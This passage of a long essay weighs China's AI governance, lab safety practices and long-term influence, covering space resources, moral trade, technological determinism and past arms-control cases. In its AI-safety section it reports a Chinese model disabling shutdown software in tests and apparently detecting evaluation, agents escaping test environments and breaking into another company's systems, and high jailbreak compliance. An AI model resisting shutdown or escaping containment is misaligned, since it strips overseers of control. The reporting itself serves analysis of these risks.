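Beijing has begun to plan for losing control of AI, as well as for subversive content. In May 2026 it issued rules for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the rules list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which would be the world's first.

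*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), is more explicit about the long term. It warns that AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement, and that the speed and direction of that improvement might go beyond what people can foresee and control. But it also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority and sets no mandatory requirements based on a model's capabilities.

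A few Chinese experts want much more. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a September article by Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government. Zeng argued, in a newspaper the party uses to educate its officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until they can guarantee that it is controllable. But Tang Jie of the AI company Z.ai has said that superintelligence is the company's goal. And when American AI leaders called for a slower pace that month, the official newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to a CNA report with the same headline as The Standard's. This suspicion is understandable, since a slowdown proposed by the leader could preserve its lead, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing is eager to stop.

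### What Chinese labs do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that these promises closely resemble the ones Western companies had made in Seoul.

The companies have published little since. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have tested models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese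 developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

Chinese models are also easier to misuse. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers at the China Media Project took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. Those models date from 2025, but in September 2026 Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reported that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

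This is strong evidence about misuse but weak evidence about misalignment, because a model that helps a terrorist is too obedient, and the fear about superintelligence is that it will not obey at all. The most relevant test comes from Fangcun, a safety group in Beijing. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when Fangcun warned DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. If future models resist more cleverly, the person responsible for shutting them down may be unable to do so.

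American models are no better on this evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of the platform Hugging Face. The Chinese model Kimi K3 got past a British test environment in August, but Colville says no outside evaluator has shown a Chinese model escaping from a properly secured environment or breaking into another organisation's systems. Chinese models may be safer in this respect, or they may just be less capable or less closely studied.

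The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best companies lacked credible long-term plans for managing the risks. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, all three Chinese companies in the index received D grades, while the top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got no higher than the C range. But the reviewers praised China's compulsory incident reporting and content labelling, which make its companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

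### Bad news in an authoritarian system

Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. The public learned about the July break-in from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account, and Colville argues that both victims and developers would be less likely to speak out in China. Z.ai, for example, used to keep a public list of software flaws its model had found. It has removed the list and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

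If an engineer at a Chinese lab discovered that a model was deceiving its developers, they would have to tell their superiors and hope that each of them passed the warning on. The people in this chain would often have reasons not to. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from starving villages. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus.

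The same outbreak supports Shih's side of the argument. The government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days after publicly confirming that the virus was spreading between people. The party may learn of a danger slowly but then act very fast. That could work well against an AI that became dangerous over several years, but a delay of a few weeks might be fatal if AI were improving quickly. A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, which would pressure officials to ignore early warnings.

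### Solid comparisons and guesses

The best-supported comparisons are about the present. The party represses its citizens far more than the American government does, and Chinese citizens have no peaceful way to remove it. Chinese labs publish less about safety than the leading American labs, and Chinese models have been easier to misuse. But it is mostly guesswork whether a permanently secure party would become gentler, how much moral progress it would prevent, and which government would stop a dangerous AI sooner. The punishment survey is very weak evidence on whether a future led by the party would be worse.

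The most important difference is that Americans can still correct their government's mistakes, so the comparison depends heavily on whether they still can when superintelligence arrives. If they can, there is perhaps an 85% chance that a future led by the party would be worse than one led by the United States. If a president or a company has already seized permanent control, the odds are closer to even. If American democracy has a 75% chance of lasting that long, the overall probability is about 76%. These figures are judgements about which future would be worse, and nobody has a good estimate of how much worse. A longtermist would need that estimate before accepting a greater risk of war or misalignment to prevent a future led by the party.

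## How much influence would China keep if things go well?

If China would have only a small share of influence over the long-run future, it matters much less whether party rule would be worse than the alternatives. China's share depends partly on which good outcome occurs. The United States and its allies might reach superintelligence a year or two before China, and the two sides might stay at peace. Several powers might reach superintelligence at about the same time, with none able to dominate. Or one aligned AI system or coalition might become a hegemon and treat everyone else generously.

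### A peaceful American lead

If AI squeezes a century of technological progress into less than ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a lead of a year or two could amount to 10–20 years of progress at today's pace. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed, take control of resources in space and stop anyone else from doing the same. It calls this speculative, and there are several obstacles.

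China's nuclear arsenal is the most obvious reason it would keep some influence. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If each warhead is a separate target, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of destroying all 600 needs a 99.98% chance of destroying each one. An attacker with superintelligence might find a shortcut, such as disabling the system that sends launch orders. But nobody could fully test such an attack in advance, so a US president who ordered one would risk the destruction of American cities in retaliation.

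Democracies have also been reluctant to disarm nuclear rivals by force. In 1963 President Kennedy's officials sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear programme, but Moscow was not interested. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, but it never launched one. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This record is only partly reassuring, because an attack on China would have killed a great many people, and a president who could disarm China without casualties might be less reluctant.

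A lead in AI wouldn't move existing factories to the United States either. In its essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the workers and machines are already elsewhere. With guidance from American AI, workers in a German factory might build better robots, but those robots, and the ones they built next, would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed to provide that guidance, the German owners might keep most of the gains. The same reasoning applies to China, which has about 30% of world manufacturing, unless the US government bans the sale of AI services there.

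Know-how is hard to contain as well. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model. The announcement alone, with a graph showing how the model improved when it had more computing power to work out its answers, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign buyers can take apart chips and robots, and spies can steal what is not for sale. Many Americans would object to the effort needed to stop all this, because it could mean shutting out other democracies and making the United States itself poorer. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power in Washington might make the effort anyway. (Whether policies to preserve a lead would work is a separate question.)

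If other countries get advanced AI first, China's share of world output could fall quickly. China now produces about 17%. For a rough calculation, suppose AI lets every other economy double in size each year, the pace at which Forethought thinks factories and machines might multiply after AGI, while China's economy doesn't grow until it gets the same technology. China's share would fall to 9% after one year and 5% after two. Once China had the technology and was growing as fast as everyone else, its share would stop falling.

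If China kept growing more slowly than the rest of the world, its share would continue to shrink. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander imagines the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%, which would multiply the ratio of America's economy to China's by nine after ten years. If the rest of the world kept pace with America, China's share would drop from 17% to about 2%. Copying would raise this share. With a lead of a year or two, about 5–10% seems most likely, and anywhere from 2% to 15% is plausible.

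Even a large lead might not last, because growth should slow as the leader approaches the limits of technology, giving other countries time to catch up. But Forethought points out that the leader could claim resources in space before they did. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share permanently.

### Several powers and the division of space

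If several powers reach superintelligence together, China can keep its share only if defending is easier than attacking in space, and the smaller its share, the bigger the defensive advantage it needs. If an attacker needed three times the defender's resources to win, a country facing everyone else combined would be safe only if it held more than 25% of all resources. If attackers needed ten times as much, about 9% would be enough, and at 100 times, 1% would be. China's likely share is enough at ten to one but probably not at three to one.

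Strong defences would make early claims very valuable. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that almost all the resources anyone could ever use are outside the solar system, so deciding who owns them means deciding who owns nearly everything. Even within the solar system, one percent of the sun's output is about 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

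The law on such claims is weak. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both countries have joined, bans national appropriation of space, but countries disagree about what that covers. Under the American-led Artemis Accords, extracting resources is not inherently appropriation, according to the Stimson Center's *The Multi-Aligned in Orbital Space*. China has not signed the Accords and is recruiting countries for its own lunar base. A power could occupy the best sites and orbits without formally claiming any territory.

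A country's share of space resources need not match its share of the world economy. If resources were divided by economic size, a country with 20% of world output would get 20% of them. But Forethought thinks the winner could plausibly take nearly everything, so that a country with 60% of world output might get more than 90%. An episode of Forethought's podcast discusses possible advantages of going first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trial and error, and building with material already in space. One commenter on the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the first power to start a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage, and that this is probably only 10–35 years away.

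America has the better rockets for now. *Space Race in the 21st Century*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the cost of reaching low orbit at $857 per kilogram on the partly reusable Falcon 9 and $8,571 on China's Long March 2D. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the Long March 2D is an old, single-use design. SCSP sees no sign that China will lack very large rockets or frequent reusable launches this decade. China's factories would then matter more, because industrialising space requires building a great deal of equipment on Earth.

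Claims on space may also become worthless. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. In the comments, one reader accepts that they may not survive, but thinks AI might well keep following its makers' instructions, as it does now, instead of redistributing everything according to its own view of the good. The doubt about property rights is stronger for company shares than for governments' claims, because a government with its own superintelligence could defend its claims by force.

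Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that if borders were safe from conquest, nobody could stop a neighbour from creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The powers might also waste much of what they were competing for by using up resources to send their probes out slightly faster. An agreed division would avoid that waste, but would not give anyone outside China a say in what happens in the Chinese part.

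If the powers arrive together and divide space roughly by economic and industrial strength, China would probably get 10–30% of it. A long industrial advance would make the top of that range more likely.

### What would be a fair share?

A hegemon could give China as much or as little as it liked, so China's share would depend on what the hegemon thought was fair. Common ways of dividing things give very different answers:

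| Rule for dividing new resources | China's share |
|---|---|
| Equally among people alive now | 17% |
| Equally among people alive in 2100 | about 6% |
| By present economic output | 17–19% |
| By present manufacturing output | about 30% |
| By present AI computing power | 5–8% |
| Equally among UN member states | 0.5% |

China has about a sixth of the world's people, down from more than a fifth in 1990. An equal share per person is the easiest rule to defend, because nobody deserves less of the future for being born in China. But that argument supports giving 17% to China's 1.4 billion people, not to the party-state. The party might control little of that share if each person could choose what to do with their part or take it to another society, but it would control all of it if the hegemon gave the whole share to Beijing.

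Giving shares to individuals would not be enough if the government could take them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, the LessWrong reply to *AI 2040*, compares tradable claims on space with the vouchers for shares in state companies that ordinary Russians received in the 1990s. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few owners ended up in control. The reply proposes making the shares impossible to sell or transfer. In China, officials could still press people to use their shares as the party wished, and only a power able to overrule Beijing could stop them.

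The same post suggests allocating the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell for a later process. *AI 2040*'s supplement on space similarly suggests dividing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Dividing resources in stages would make the exact year AGI arrived less important, and would also shrink China's total if each round were divided by population.

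China might not want to rely on a hegemon's generosity, which is a reason for it to seek an early deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such a deal to home insurance, which you have to buy before lightning strikes.

But mutual benefit alone does not determine what share is fair. In Forethought's earlier example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. If China had a 20% chance of winning instead of 50%, it would prefer any certain amount above about 6 units to the gamble, and the United States would prefer any certain amount above about 1,600. Both would therefore gain from a deal that gave China anything between 0.06% and 84% of the total. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives China a little over 20%.

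A generous hegemon would probably attach conditions. The nightwatchman proposal would put a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system, with the power to stop settlers from stealing others' resources, building weapons that could destroy the universe, or causing astronomical suffering. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves. China could keep its language, its institutions and perhaps one-party rule, but it could not mistreat digital minds on a vast scale.

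These conditions would be hard to get right. The AI Futures Project admits that even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard about where to draw the line on torture and slavery. Forethought adds that bad rules could become permanent, and that a bug shared by every nightwatchman could endanger every colony. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the systems would enforce only the narrow rules. Beijing would be even more suspicious, especially if the hegemon were American.

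In this scenario, it seems reasonable to guess that China would keep 10–20% of resources, but the party's influence could be much smaller. If a hegemon divided resources by population and protected individuals' choices, Chinese people would have a large share of the future even if the party had little.

### Is a Chinese share a loss?

If China typically keeps about 15% of the future, and there is about a 10% chance that party rule lasts for centuries, the expected share of the future under lasting party rule is only about 1.5%. That is still enormous in absolute terms, and the party could also influence the governments that come after it.

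Even the part the party controls need not be a complete loss to people with other values, because they could make moral trades with the party. Ord's *Moral Trade* introduced this idea, which also applies to small bargains. For example, a vegetarian might agree to give more to a friend's favourite charity if the friend stops eating meat.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the cosmos. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable utopia, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

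A small example with invented numbers shows how China might fit in. Suppose there are 100 regions of space, 10 near the Earth and 90 far away. China owns a fifth of each (2 near and 18 far), and a coalition of other countries owns the rest. Suppose also that China cares mostly about the near regions, valuing each at 9 points and all 90 far regions together at 10. The coalition values every region at 1 point. Each side would score 100 if it owned everything.

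Without trade, China scores 20 and the coalition 80. If China swaps its 18 far regions for the coalition's 8 near ones, both sides score 90. China then gets most of what it wants with a tenth of the territory.

Trade can also change how people use resources without any territory changing hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, provided this cost little. Outsiders might make the same offer to Beijing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe "hybrid goods", such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which could satisfy people who disagree about whether happiness or wisdom matters.

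A swap of territory is fairly easy to check, because each side can see who occupies what, but promises about how to use the territory are harder to check. The nightwatchman essay gives the example of someone in the Andromeda galaxy who breaks a promise to someone on Earth. The news would take about two million years to arrive, and the person on Earth would have kept their side of the bargain all that time for nothing.

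### Threats and rival uses

Moral trade fails when both sides want the same resources for opposed ends. If Beijing also valued all 100 regions equally, and each side thought the other's use of them was worthless, no swap would help and the scores would stay at 20 and 80. If each side thought the other's use was actively bad, the coalition would score less than 80 even before any negotiation. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that similar values can make trade harder. For example, two people who want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

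It is hard to say which case China would resemble. If Beijing's aims stayed as limited as they mostly seem to be on Earth, a small part of space could satisfy them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think advice from superintelligent AI and vast wealth could lead many more people to want as much as they can get.

Threats are more dangerous because they can leave people worse off than if they had nobody to trade with. Suppose one power does not care about digital minds and threatens to fill its 18 far regions with suffering ones. If the coalition counts each of those regions as −5 points, carrying out the threat would lower the coalition's score from 80 to −10. The coalition would rather hand over all its own territory to prevent that. Rewarding better treatment of digital minds could encourage such threats, since a government might begin mistreating them to be rewarded for stopping.

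MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, on many moral views, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources. They are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether that system would be stable. The problem is not specific to China, since an American president or a company with its own superintelligence could make the same threats. People who care most about others' suffering would be the easiest to extort.

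### A check on other powers

Some people think it would be useful for China to keep a share of influence even if the party's values are bad. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues for preventing any single country from becoming a hegemon, because even a democracy could later turn autocratic. This danger is real if American democracy has only about a 75% chance of surviving until superintelligence arrives. A strong China would then offer some protection against an American dictator.

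MacAskill (2025) gives a more general reason in *Better Futures*. He thinks we know so little about what the best future would be like that humanity should aim for "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish and many futures are still possible. *Convergence and Compromise* also gives grounds to doubt that the modern spread of liberal values shows they are right. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and people would probably see that as moral progress too. Chinese traditions could therefore contribute something that a wholly Western future would lack, but censorship makes it harder for the party to pass on the best of them.

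In the LessWrong discussion of *How to make the future better*, MacAskill added that a lone dictator is unlikely to have good moral views and would have nobody to trade with. A commenter replied that a more competitive, decentralised world might more easily derail philosophical progress and lose opportunities far more valuable than ordinary trade. This is a fair objection to dividing power in general, but a hegemon would help only if it used its security to think carefully and allowed dissent.

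How useful China is as a check on other powers also depends on what it can reach. Before anyone settles space, a nuclear-armed China can deter an American government from taking over the world. If strong defences later make every power safe inside its own borders, neither China nor the United States will be able to restrain what the other's rulers do at home. Dividing the future among several powers would then protect people only if they could leave, and the Chinese Communist Party, which already controls who gets a passport, might not let people in China do so.

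## Can anyone steer the development of technology?

Any plan to offset Chinese influence through technology assumes that people can change which technologies arrive, when they arrive or who gets them first. Technological determinists doubt this, and think a government that tries will at most cause a delay.

### The determinist case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an unusually strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, and they end the essay by inviting engineers to apply.

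Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inventions that several people made at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see AI as similar. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

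Societies that had no contact with each other have also made similar discoveries. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The essay concludes that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Rivals then adopt whatever gives them an edge. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because countries that reject it can burn coal or gas instead. They accept that human cloning is an exception, but point out that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.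 Their claim is therefore limited to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. They think nobody can permanently give these up, but delay may be possible.

Who develops a technology first can matter a great deal. It hardly matters now whether Hall or Héroult was first, but it would have mattered if Germany had built the atomic bomb before the United States. If AI speeds up progress as much as some people expect, a two-year delay like the one before GPT-4 could determine which country becomes dominant.

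Even nuclear weapons, the essay's main example of a technology nobody could control, have spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. China helped Pakistan with its bomb in the 1980s, but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

### Competition as the driving force

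Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a more careful version of determinism in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts that people choose which technologies to use, but argues that if one group uses a new technology to become richer or stronger, its rivals must eventually adopt it or fall behind. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

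Dafoe's theory also explains why historians and economists disagree about determinism. Historians who study one invention see people arguing, making mistakes and choosing between designs, while economists who study several centuries see trends that nobody chose. Dafoe compares these two scales to the movement of water, where wind causes the ripples and the moon causes the tides.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Farmers kept many firearms to protect their crops, so Dafoe goes too far when he says Japan forgot how to make them. But Japan's weapons did lag far behind Western ones for about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded trade. The regime fell within 15 years, and the new government set out to copy Western industry as fast as it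 could.

China's rulers learned a similar lesson. The Ming dynasty ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and four centuries later British steamships helped to defeat the Qing. The Communist Party teaches that "the backward will be beaten". Leaders who believe this will probably refuse to give up a powerful technology unless they are confident that their rivals have given it up too.

Competition can force countries to adopt technologies only while they can threaten each other. A hegemon would escape that pressure, and so would a power with very strong defences in space, as Japan did before the steamship. Dafoe's theory therefore gives little reason to expect that competition will undo a lock-in. Competition may leave governments little choice about whether to build advanced AI, but once they are secure, they may be largely free to choose what to do next.

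### Order, timing and form

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that the Mechanize argument is impossible to disprove, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. Drago's company builds AI models that work for individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute.

Drago thinks societies at the same level of technology can choose what to build first. For example, a country can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows. Some societies also ignore useful inventions for a long time. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Historians often blame the lack of animals to pull carts, but people could have pushed the carts themselves. The Chinese had wheelbarrows by the second century AD. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years but apparently didn't adopt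 the wheelbarrow until around 1200. A delay of a thousand years is short on the scale that longtermists care about, though empires can rise and fall in that time.

People can also influence the form a technology takes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of refrigerators, which could have burned gas. Most use electricity because power companies influenced what people bought.

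Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar panels for decades before the panels could compete with coal, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as they made more. Germany, for example, began guaranteeing high prices for solar power in 2000. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity. But China makes more than 80% of solar panels, and its industry gained most from the change in technology that Western governments brought about. A country that wants to offset Chinese influence also has to think about who will manufacture the technologies it promotes.

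A determinist can accept most of this. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller believes that technology largely determines what a society is like, but still thinks it matters how the society gets there. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller expects the arrival of advanced AI to go better if liberal democracies control it.

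Other critics point to individuals whose decisions could have changed history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but it had no effect on which weapons existed. So the example is better evidence that people can use dangerous technology wisely than that they can choose what to invent.

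### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, a position close to determinism. But he thought people could affect how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In biology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

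Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce, but it also makes an autocracy easier to run, which matters when the concern is China. Keeping a lead was also part of the idea from the beginning, since he thought technologies useful for both attack and defence were worth developing if responsible countries did it, because this would increase their superiority over potential enemies.

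*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), recommends advancing three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as seat belts do for cars. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes replace it, as solar power can replace coal. The strategy works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and can change when it arrives relative to others. The researchers conclude that both are sometimes possible.

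Dafoe co-wrote the 2022 paper, but he told 80,000 Hours that there are good reasons to doubt how often this will work. Someone has to identify two technologies within reach, when companies would pay a great deal to know of even one. That person then has to predict the effects of each, including the later inventions it would make possible. The effort also makes a difference only if nobody else would have developed the safer technology anyway.

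In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds the political condition that technologies should make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin argues that where attack is easy, people constantly risk either catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently.

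Buterin doesn't think slowing technology down is enough, because delay has large downsides and whoever cheats most will get ahead. But he finds compelling the objection that his own approach may not produce defences in time if superintelligence is only a few years away. Most of the problems that better technology has solved, such as smog, were visible for years before anyone fixed them, and a misaligned superintelligence might not leave that much time. If holding people legally liable for the harm their AI causes proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

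Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early attempt at differential development in China. Followers of the philosopher Mozi helped cities under attack and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make conquest impractical. This didn't work for long. The state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, and the Mohist school soon disappeared.

### Technologies that would affect Chinese influence

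Some technologies could make agreements between rivals easier to check. Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off China's while leaving America's running. That might answer one of Beijing's most obvious fears. But the system would have to include chips made by Huawei, and Chinese engineers would need to confirm that the American ones had no hidden way around the signature requirement. Another useful tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might eventually use one to prove that it had kept to a limit without handing over its model.

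Defences against cyber and biological attack would have mixed effects on Chinese influence. Security software that made Taiwan's power grid harder to hack could help Taiwan resist Chinese coercion for longer, but the same software would protect the Chinese Communist Party's systems from foreign intelligence agencies. Air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that any hospital could make seem better on balance, because they would save lives in every country and weaken the case for mass surveillance to prevent bioterrorism.

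Private and censorship-resistant communication would affect the party most directly, because the party relies on controlling what people say to each other. Much of this technology already exists, but the party has been good at limiting its use. China blocked WhatsApp in 2017 and Signal in 2021. In October 2022 some people spread protest posters with AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones. The next month Apple changed the feature in China so that a phone would accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. Better encryption won't get around a government's control over which apps people can install. It might do more in countries that buy Chinese surveillance equipment but don't have China's control over phones and the internet.

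Drago also wants people to have cheap AI models that they can run on their own computers, so that a few companies don't control the whole economy. Chinese companies already supply many of the best such models. A policy that aimed to keep people from using Chinese AI could therefore make AI more centralised, at least until Western companies released open models that were as good.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

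In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries soon banned human cloning. China's health ministry banned it in 2003, along with editing the genes of embryos for reproduction. In 2005 China voted against a UN declaration on human cloning, but mainly because it also condemned cloning embryos for research. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

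The ban on editing embryos failed at least once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. A court in Shenzhen found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known.

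This shows that the party-state will enforce a limit when it wants to, but it gives up very little by enforcing this one. A country that cloned its best mathematicians would have to wait 20 years for the clones to grow up. Barnett and colleagues' explanation of this case is therefore convincing. The temptation to allow embryo editing may grow if it becomes safe and parents can use it to have healthier or more intelligent children. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research it.

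### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed.

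China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and says it has never had such weapons. The US State Department believes China once had an offensive programme, and has said it doesn't know whether China eliminated it. The convention provides no way to settle the question, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001.

The ban has had some success. No state has used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. But this may have more to do with the weapons' drawbacks than with the treaty. Biological weapons act slowly and are hard to aim, and a contagious one could infect the attacker's own people. Countries with nuclear weapons also have a more reliable way to deter their enemies. If an attacker could vaccinate its own population against an engineered virus before releasing it, these reasons for restraint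 would be much weaker.

The Soviet case is the worst precedent for an unverified agreement on AI. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed the Americans were cheating too, so without verification, America's restraint did little to reassure them.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million to close its CFC production, and in 2007 China announced that it had ended nearly all of it, more than two years ahead of the deadline.

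In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. Investigators found Chinese factories using it illegally to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the alternatives. The next year, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government raided factories and increased monitoring. Global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019, and the cheating probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

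This agreement worked partly because companies had good substitutes, poorer countries got money, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join. Scientists could also detect cheating from outside China, without Beijing's permission. In 2002, Bostrom used CFCs as an example of a technology where imperfect enforcement might be good enough. A few illegal factories could not destroy the ozone layer in six years. Imperfect enforcement may not be enough for superintelligence, because a single secret project might be able to build a dangerous one.

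### Mirror life

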